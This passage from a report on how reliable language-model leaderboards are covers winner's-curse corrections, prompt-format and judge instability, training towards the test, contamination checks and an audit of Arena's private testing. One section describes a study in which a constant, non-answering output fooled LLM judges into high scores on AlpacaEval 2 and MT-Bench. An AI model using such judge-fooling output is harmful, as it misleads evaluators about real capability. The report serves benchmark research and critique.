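Xu and colleagues also used the samples to give each entry a rank interval, the range of places that covers at least 80% of its results. Each leader's interval ran from first to sixth. They then grouped entries into tiers, adding the next entry on the list as long as all the intervals in the tier shared at least one place. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 could plausibly have been sixth. With more cautious intervals the top tier grows, to 24 entries at 95% and 29 at 99%.

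During 2025 the highest score on this board rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An increase of half a point is weak evidence that the new entry is better, but the seven records were not necessarily false. Each previous record was also a winning score and so probably inflated too, so comparing one record with the next cancels out part of the inflation.

The same method gave very different corrections on other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues applied it to 14, of which the table shows seven.

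| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| LiveBench, combined | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
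| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The corrections ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test, and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Shorter tests tend to need larger corrections, but length is not the only factor. The Telecom and Retail tests both have 114 tasks and seven entries, but Telecom, which has a clear leader, needed a correction of only 0.18 points, compared with 2.20 for Retail.

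LiveBench's results also support averaging. The top tiers of its coding, language and instruction tests have 2, 4 and 19 entries respectively, but when Xu and colleagues pooled the tasks, one entry ranked alone at the top. A combined score can hide a weakness, as it did with Jais, but luck affects it less because it draws on more tasks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the entries on one half and tested the winner on the other. On average over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before correction and off by 0.73 points afterwards. These errors are larger than on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. Any one corrected score was still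 typically off by about 1.5 points, so 78.3% is a better estimate than 79.2% but still imprecise.

The method can also correct too much. In another two-model simulation, the true scores were ten points apart, so the better model hardly needed luck to win and its score was almost unbiased, but the bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 points. The method also doesn't correct for contamination or for developers who publish only their best attempt. Hidden test sets don't remove the winner's curse either, because luck affects scores on private questions just as much as on public ones. Longer tests reduce the curse, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

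### What counts as the sample?

A rank interval depends on what we assume would change if someone reran the test. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the results of 15 models on MMLU. Each model answered 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 different prompt wordings per question, giving 570,000 results per model.

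They tested whether one model in each pair was better by more than chance would explain. A model's interval depends on how many others are clearly better or clearly worse, as with Arena's rank spread. However, this method compares two models on the same questions, while Arena's checks whether their separate margins of error overlap.

When Neuhof and Benjamini treated all 570,000 results as separate pieces of evidence, each model had a single rank, with almost no uncertainty. But this ranking applies only to these questions, subjects and prompts. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of those they might have tested, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. When they treated the prompts as the sample instead, the ranking was about as clear as at first, even with only 57 prompts to match the number of subjects.

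By the researchers' criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects showed little or no difference between the models. On virology, all 15 models were almost equal. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically clear. When the researchers ignored differences of less than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped in every version of the analysis.

Applying their approach to QIMMA means treating its 14 benchmarks as a sample of the tasks people might want an Arabic model to do. Jais's lead over Qwen is then 0.06 points, with a standard error of about 3.1. Nobody chose the benchmarks at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a new set of Arabic tests would be about as likely to put Qwen first as Jais.

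### The case for a single number

The best argument for a single score is that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how 15 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. At that level, two tests agree on which of two models is better about three times out of four.

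The median correlation between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, was 0.79, only a little higher than the 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If skill at mathematics had little to do with skill at programming, the second figure should have been much lower.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. For someone choosing between two models released in the same month, 0.73 probably overstates how closely the benchmarks agree.

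### One ability per model, one difficulty per test

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this agreement. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If C is a model's ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

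This is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for votes, with a benchmark in place of the second model. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model whose ability improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it is of little use for comparing models far above or below that level, since they all score close to 100% or 0%.

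The computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the published scores. It can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test, model Y scores 40% on a hard one, and model Z scores 80% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts X about 8.1 points above Z and Y about 4.4 points above Z, so X is about 3.7 points ahead of Y. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* to link around 40 benchmarks and 200 models without running any new tests.

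This solves some problems with a plain average. A model doesn't lose points because nobody has run it on an easy test, and a saturated benchmark has little influence on the order of the leading models. The index also includes margins of error. In an Epoch AI table whose newest models date from June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 followed with 161.00. Their intervals ran from 158 to 170 and from 158 to 169, so these scores were not a good reason to prefer either.

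The winner's curse may still affect the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, when a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, the index takes the highest score on each benchmark to show what the model can do at its best. But the highest of several scores is more likely to be lucky, so a model tested at many settings may gain a small advantage over one tested only once.

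### What one ability leaves out

A single ability value cannot describe the difference between Jais and Qwen, because the formula predicts that two models with the same ability will match on every benchmark. Jais and Qwen have nearly the same average on QIMMA, so fitting the formula would probably give them similar abilities. Qwen's 29-point lead on the second programming benchmark would then count as noise, even though it is the most important difference between them for anyone who wants a program written.

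Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low index value and still be very good in its own field, and Ho and colleagues describe the assumption of a single ability as over-simplified. The index also estimates each test's influence from the data. This avoids arguments about weights, but the results of a good test of, say, Arabic poetry might not follow the general pattern, and such a test will tend to look noisy and count for less.

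In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the single score that best summarises results across benchmarks accounts for about half of their variation. Some of the rest is noise. A second, much weaker pattern distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what Anthropic was known to be concentrating on.

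Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more detailed data: the answers of over 4,000 models to individual questions on Hugging Face's second suite. They compared six theories of how the models' abilities might be organised. In one test, they measured how well each theory separated right answers from wrong ones in data they had set aside, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The theory with a single general ability scored 0.90, and adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95. So a single general ability predicts the answers well, but models also have measurable strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks.

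Those 4,000 models ranged from very small to very large, and about 40% of the variation in their scores was associated with size. Such large differences make a general ability easy to find, as with Epoch AI's old and new models. *ADELE technical blog* reports that earlier researchers disagreed, with Burnell and colleagues (2023) finding three separate abilities in models' scores and Ilic (2023) finding only one.

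Hardy and colleagues' work gives a reason to prefer an estimated ability to a plain average. Larger models tend to score higher, but with raw scores, the strength of this relationship varied a lot with the benchmark and the kind of model. Its reliability was 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.97 when the researchers used the estimated general ability. Some benchmarks behaved differently, however, and the researchers found that progress on one could accompany worse results on another.

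Even a strong correlation doesn't explain why models' scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. Or the skills may be separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but the difference matters for tasks that nobody has tested. If there is one underlying ability, a high index value is good evidence that a model will do well on a new task. If the skills are separate, it mostly shows that the developer has worked on the kinds of task in the index. Jais and Qwen are only one pair of models, but they look more like the second case, because Jais's nine-point lead on Arabic culture didn't carry over to programming.

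## Controlled experiments on test settings and on training towards the test

Published scores rarely show why two results differ. QIMMA and HELM Arabic reported very different ArabicMMLU scores for the same Qwen model, but they used different prompts and scoring methods, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An experiment can separate such causes by changing only one thing at a time.

### Twelve models, 26 ways of asking

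*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) varied only the harness. It tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, the four tests that Hugging Face's leaderboard launched with. The models always gave their most probable answer, so their answers could not vary by chance.

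Each model answered every question under 26 settings. Twenty-four combined four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options and required the model to answer with a letter or number. In the other two, the prompt contained no list of options. The harness attached each option to the question in turn and chose the one whose words the model assigned the highest probability. All 26 settings resemble ones that evaluators already use, and Parupudi considers them equally defensible.

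| How the harness put the question | Settings | Model in first place | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled A. to D. | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 87–89% |
| Options labelled (A) to (D) | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 81–82% |
| Options labelled 1. to 4. | 6 | Qwen3 14B in all six | 60–63% |
| Options labelled A) to D), with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two | 74–75% |
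| No list of options | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in one, Mixtral 8x7B in the other | 61% |

Gemma 4 31B's scores ranged from 31% to 89%. Mixtral came eleventh under the reference setting (options A. to D. in their original order) but first under another, though only by three questions. The margins between Gemma and Qwen were much larger. Gemma won by at least 158 questions when the options had plain letters, and Qwen won by at least 91 when they had numbers.

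On average, 85% of the answers that a model got right under the reference setting were wrong under at least one of the other 25 settings. Because a single failure is enough to count, this figure can be high even if each setting spoils few answers. If each of the other settings independently spoiled only 7% of the right answers, about 84% would still fail at least once.

Parupudi measured the effect on ranks, which is easier to interpret, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between the reference ranking and the other 25 averaged 0.42, which means that changing the setting reversed, on average, about 29% of the 66 pairs, or 19 of them.

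The 26 settings may not be equally good. The best score fell from 88% to 63% when the labels changed from letters to numbers, which would probably make a maintainer suspect a fault. The harness limited answers to a few words and marked an answer wrong if it could not find a letter or number in it. Parupudi recorded these unreadable answers but did not separate them from wrong ones in the analysis. Some of the changes in rank may therefore reflect how well models followed the format, which was also the problem with DROP, GSM8K and MATH on Hugging Face's board. Gemma wins 16 of the 18 settings that remain after excluding the numbered options and the two settings with no list.

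That is less reassuring given that Hugging Face's maintainers took eight months to find the fault in MATH. Changing the scoring method also did the most damage of the three changes Parupudi tested. When only the order of the options changed, models answered an average of 60% of all questions correctly under every ordering. The equivalent figure was 40% when only the prompt format changed and 31% when only the scoring method did, even though Parupudi tested just three scoring variants. Evaluators often control the order of the options, but many papers don't say which scoring method they used.

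Parupudi makes the stronger claim that almost all of the gap between models next to each other in the ranking came from questions on which at least one model's result depended on the setting. The analysis compared 11 pairs of neighbouring models using only the questions that each model got either right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26. On these questions, five pairs had identical results and four differed on one question.

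This finding is weaker than it looks. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair, and a model's result stays the same across all 26 settings only if the question is very easy or very hard for it. Two models of similar ability will mostly agree on such questions even if one is better on all the questions in between. Parupudi says the models are not necessarily equal, and part of the ranking did hold. Llama 3.2 3B, in last place and 8.2 points behind Mixtral, never overtook it. But a lead of 5.8 points elsewhere in the table reversed under eight settings, so the size of a lead was only a rough guide to whether it would hold.

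*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same kind of instability. It measured how more than 20 small changes to MMLU, such as replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols or putting every correct answer in the same position, affected the ranking of 11 models. Some models moved by up to eight places. Yi-6B fell from third to seventh or eighth under two of the changes, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are about the same size, never moved by more than two places. The researchers suspected that Yi had fitted the style of the benchmark too closely, but they could not check because its training data was not public.

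When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, Yi-6B's score fell from 41.3% to 33.0% and its rank from third to ninth. By the accuracies they list, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Chance probably explains part of this result. The three subjects had only about 300 questions between them, so each score had a standard error of nearly three points, and many of the models were closer together than that. Chance matters far less in the tests on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that some changes to the test harness hardly affected the ranks.

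### Judges that change their minds

Many tests now ask for written answers and use an LLM judge to grade them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it grades the same answers again. Ten models answered 500 requests from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real requests to Chatbot Arena. For each request, the judge compared the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and picked a winner or declared a tie. Ayyagari ran every comparison ten times, using a fixed version of the judge set to choose its most probable words. People often assume that these precautions make the verdicts repeatable.

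With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons, and the verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of them. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when cloud servers process many requests together, but did not test this. No model's overall win or loss against the GPT-4 baseline changed, however, and the sets of models in the top one, three and five were the same in all ten runs.

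Unstable verdicts left the ranking almost unchanged, although changes to the harness had rearranged it. Random errors mostly cancel out when a board adds up hundreds of verdicts. Suppose that about 62 of a model's 500 verdicts are unstable and that each is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The number of wins would then typically vary by about four, or 0.8 percentage points. A model with 275 wins would have 25 more than half, so this variation would almost never turn its overall win into a loss.

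A change of harness, by contrast, can shift a large share of one model's answers in the same direction. When Parupudi numbered the options, Gemma lost first place under all six option orders. Adding more questions would make the measurement of that drop more precise but would not make the drop smaller.

The two studies also reported different measures. An overall win or loss against one baseline is much less likely to change than the order of 12 models. But Ayyagari also calculated Kendall's correlation for full rankings, which allows a fairer comparison.

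| Judge on Arena-Hard | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Average correlation between its own rankings | Correlation with Gemini's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0.96 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Rerunning the same judge gave correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but replacing Gemini with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the correlation to 0.42, the same as in the harness study. Changing the judge, like changing the harness, has a systematic effect that averaging over more requests doesn't remove. Part of the disagreement between the judges may come from a length limit that cut off some of the longer answers, because judges may differ in how severely they penalize unfinished answers.

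Closely matched models could still swap places when the same judge ran again. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 requests, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and the judge Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent as a judge of the top models, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

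Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini as judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In one case, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, but the cut-off answers might also explain the result.

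For a board such as the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, whose ALRAGE test relies on one Qwen judge, running the judge repeatedly would therefore address the smaller problem, its inconsistency between runs. Adding a judge from another developer would reveal more, but neither step would make up for having too few prompts. When Gemini judged Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to rank reliably, and Ayyagari calculated that the number would be the same with a perfectly consistent judge.

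### Practising for the test without seeing it

The experiments so far changed the test. Others change what the models have learned before they take it.

Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without using the test questions or copies of them, which would be contamination. A developer might train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or rewrite part of its training text as questions and answers. A less direct way is to try several mixtures of training data and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, object that some models get much more practice than others, so a comparison of scores partly measures the practice. They don't regard any of these methods as cheating.

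They tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU and GSM8K, using the same harness and method as Hugging Face's board. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models had often used more computation, so the researchers separated its effect with this formula:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

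Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the computation used in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. The point at which more computation starts to help is c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computation.

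Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal preparation |
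|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The ARC and HellaSwag results help to rule out contamination as the main cause. These tests usually do not list the options for the model, and in that format newer and older models scored almost the same. Large gaps appeared only when the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had some advantage in the usual format too. Removing the list of options from MMLU also shrank the gap there to 0.8 points. The newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more.

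The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by training copies of older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the lead of the real newer models. When the researchers then gave both groups the same further training on practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. This is strong evidence that such training alone can create a gap as large as the one on real leaderboards, although it doesn't prove that training accounts for all of the real gap.

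Differences in how much models had practised for the test affected their ranking as well as their scores. Before preparation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models for the computation they used, and Pythia, an older family of research models, did no better than guessing on MMLU. After preparation, none of the three families was clearly ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects with 36 chat models and on five of the six benchmarks in Hugging Face's second suite. The next section describes experiments with training on data from Arena.

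The newer models can still be a good choice. The comparison controls for training computation, which developers have increasingly used to train small models for longer. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a similar amount of training computation, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

### The same preparation for everyone

If uneven practice distorts rankings, giving every model the same practice might make the rankings from different tests agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on the practice questions published with each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, then tested each copy on that benchmark's real questions.

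Without preparation, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that they disagreed on about 24% of model pairs. With preparation, the average correlation rose to 0.76 and disagreement fell to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55, little higher than for unrelated benchmarks, to 0.84.

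Training the models towards the test seems to have brought out differences that already existed between them. Before that training, the researchers had measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. The resulting ranking correlated with the later benchmark rankings at 0.78 for pretrained models, but only 0.51 for chat models. This counts against the objections that so much training might make all the models alike, or that the new agreement might reflect little more than how easily a model can be trained.

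The other result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which researchers removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model scored low on a biology test, and they wanted to know whether this showed real ignorance or only a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set. The filtered model still did much worse on the biology test, so practice had not hidden its gap in knowledge.

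The results also bear on whether one general ability explains most benchmark scores. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a single pattern accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before preparation and 86% afterwards. Some apparently specialised ability may therefore reflect uneven preparation. Nobody has tried this with Jais 2 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's large lead in programming on QIMMA would remain if Jais had the same preparation.

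Preparing every model equally would be hard on a live leaderboard. Hugging Face tested more than 11,000 models on its board, and preparing each one separately for six benchmarks would have taken about 66,000 training runs. Many newer benchmarks have no practice questions, and the developers of closed models often don't let outsiders train them. Reasoning tests add another difficulty, because the same model can score very differently depending on which reasoning examples it practises on, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026). That paper proposes a form of preparation that needs no separate training set.

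The rankings also differ from those on most boards because they show which model is likely to be best after more training. That is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but a school that wants to use one as it comes would do better to look at scores from before the extra training.

### Fresh copies of an old test

Another way to detect inflated scores is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. If a model does well on the old questions because it has seen them, its score should fall on the new ones.

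In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI built a private test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. Others solved them independently, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. After more checks, and after matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained.

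Scores could also fall because the new problems were harder, so the team checked for this in several ways. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, each scored about the same on both tests.

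Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new test. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at nearly every size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test also tended to show larger drops, as would be expected if they had partly memorised it.

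A model whose score dropped could still be useful. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Users of Hugging Face's board had also said that some contaminated merges were still useful.

The evidence on ranks is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI found that the Mistral models remained among the strongest open ones even after their scores dropped. But several little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's board did substantially worse on the new problems, while others with similar GSM8K scores held steady. The old test could therefore put such models in the wrong order. For example, if one model scores 80 on the old test and 72 on the new one, and a rival scores 75 on both, the first model leads by 5 points on the old test but trails by 3 on the new one.

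A fresh copy of a test can reveal that a model has memorised particular questions, but a model that has practised on half a million other school mathematics problems will do just as well on the copy as on the original. The small drops among leading models are therefore good evidence against heavy memorisation of GSM8K, but provide almost no evidence about training on the test task. Such training can have a larger effect than memorisation. The older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained on mathematics problems gained 22 points on GSM8K, nearly three times the largest drop on GSM1k.

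### Do ranks survive when scores do not?

Defenders of leaderboards sometimes argue that gaming does little harm to the rankings because everyone's score rises together. There is good evidence for this from image recognition. In 2019 researchers built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to see how much models had overfitted the originals. Zhang and colleagues summarise this and later work as showing that scores were often fragile, but rankings carried over surprisingly well to new test sets and even to other image tasks.

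Programs in those contests usually learned from the same supplied set of training images, so their preparation was much the same. Developers of language models choose their own training data and prepare for benchmarks to very different degrees. The claim therefore depends on similar preparation, which language models often don't have.

The better of two models stays ahead as long as its true lead is larger than the extra inflation in its rival's score. If inflation on a single test can differ by 8 points, as on GSM8K, it could reverse a lead of 3 points but not one of 20. On a board that averages six tests, an 8-point inflation on one of them adds only 1.3 points to the average. The top seven models on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard were much closer together than that, so a gain of this size would put the seventh model first. The claim is reasonable for models far apart on a board and for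 rivals trained equally towards the test, but it is a poor defence of the order at the top, where developers have most to gain.

A gamed score doesn't always belong to a capable model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a program that returned the same text whatever the request. The text answered nothing and was designed to mislead an LLM judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the program had a win rate of 86.5% against the baseline's real answers, after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, where a judge marks each answer out of 10, it scored 9.55.

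Fixed answer keys have a simpler version of this weakness. In Parupudi's reference setting, the right answer to all 679 TruthfulQA questions happened to be the first option. A program that always answered "A" would have got all of them right and scored about 39% on the whole test, compared with 25% for guessing. Parupudi found that ten of the 12 real models did worse on TruthfulQA when the right answer came first than when it came last, so the flaw had not helped most of them. Shuffling the options removes this problem. With an LLM judge, the operator would have to read some of the winning answers to catch the constant text, which is obviously not an answer.

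## Audits of Arena, the leaderboard based on human votes

Arena's main rankings have no answer key for a developer to train on and no LLM judge to fool, because visitors write the requests and vote on the answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, nevertheless found several ways in which large developers had an advantage there. (They are not the Singh and colleagues who built Arabic-DeepSeek-R1.)

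Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere and another for the Allen Institute for AI, both of which have models competing on Arena. The audit began after Cohere's staff noticed that one of the company's models was appearing in few comparisons. They asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once. Cohere would benefit from most of the recommended changes, which is a reason to check the audit's evidence closely.

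### What the auditors could see

Arena calls one comparison of two anonymous answers a battle. The team combined four kinds of data.

| Data | Amount | Period | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past battles, mostly public | About 2 million | April 2023 to January 2025 | How visitors' requests changed |
| Old copies of the leaderboard | 243 models from 42 developers | January 2024 to April 2025 | Each developer's share of battles, and removals |
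| Battles the team started itself | 5,864 | January to March 2025 | Private variants, and how often each model appeared |
| Requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 | November 2024 to April 2025 | How often visitors repeat a request |

Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the team had to look for them on the site, using a program that started about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and the program voted only for ties, so the search should not have affected the rankings.

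The team found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the company released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard during the three months and Amazon had seven, while university laboratories had none.

These figures depend on the models' own answers, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's experimental systems identified themselves as Google or OpenAI models. The team also could not attribute 14 variants to anyone. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions 27 variants in its abstract but attributes them only to "one provider".

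LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the audit's claims, including that Arena had an "unstated policy" of letting favoured developers test privately. Arena pointed out that it had published its rules on 1 March 2024, and those rules did describe private tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which it had evidently not made clear before.

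Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested private variants before that period, and it entered four on the main board as experiments for the audit. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, a laboratory that did not know about it could not benefit from it.

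### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will be about 15 points too high on average.

Let F(x) be the chance that one variant's rating comes out below x. If the variants' ratings are independent, the chance that all N come out below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x). For example, one variant has an even chance of coming out below its true rating. The chance that ten variants all do is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so the best of ten ratings is almost always too high.

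| Number of equal variants | Expected error in the best rating, if each has a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

This is another form of the winner's curse, but it affects developers unequally. A developer that enters 27 models can keep the luckiest result, while one that enters a single model has only one result to use.

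Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. A developer that picks the highest-rated variant therefore gains partly from a real difference and partly from luck, and further votes will remove only the gain from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants around an average rating of 1,200, but they report the results inconsistently. They say in one place that testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. If the variants' ratings follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

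Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily and that the result depended on it. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Luck alone should produce a gain close to that, since a rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 5 or 6 points. If the chosen variant enters the public board with an 11-point error from 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes should cut the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 more to about 1. But 11 points matters on launch day, when a new model gets the most attention, and is more than the recent gap between first and second place on the text board.

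The team also ran private tests on Arena itself. It entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' ratings were statistically consistent because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, as each margin was about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two ratings gains from this kind of random difference. However, two copies are too few to measure the usual size of the gain, and the audit's evidence that it happens is more mathematical than experimental.

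In its first public response, Arena said it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that a developer could release whichever variant had scored best and quietly withdraw the others.

Arena argues more convincingly that a test should help developers find their best model. If visitors really prefer variant 14, releasing it may be good for users as well as for its rank. This depends on whether people who use a model for work want what Arena voters want, which became a practical question when Meta released Llama 4.

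### Llama 4 Maverick

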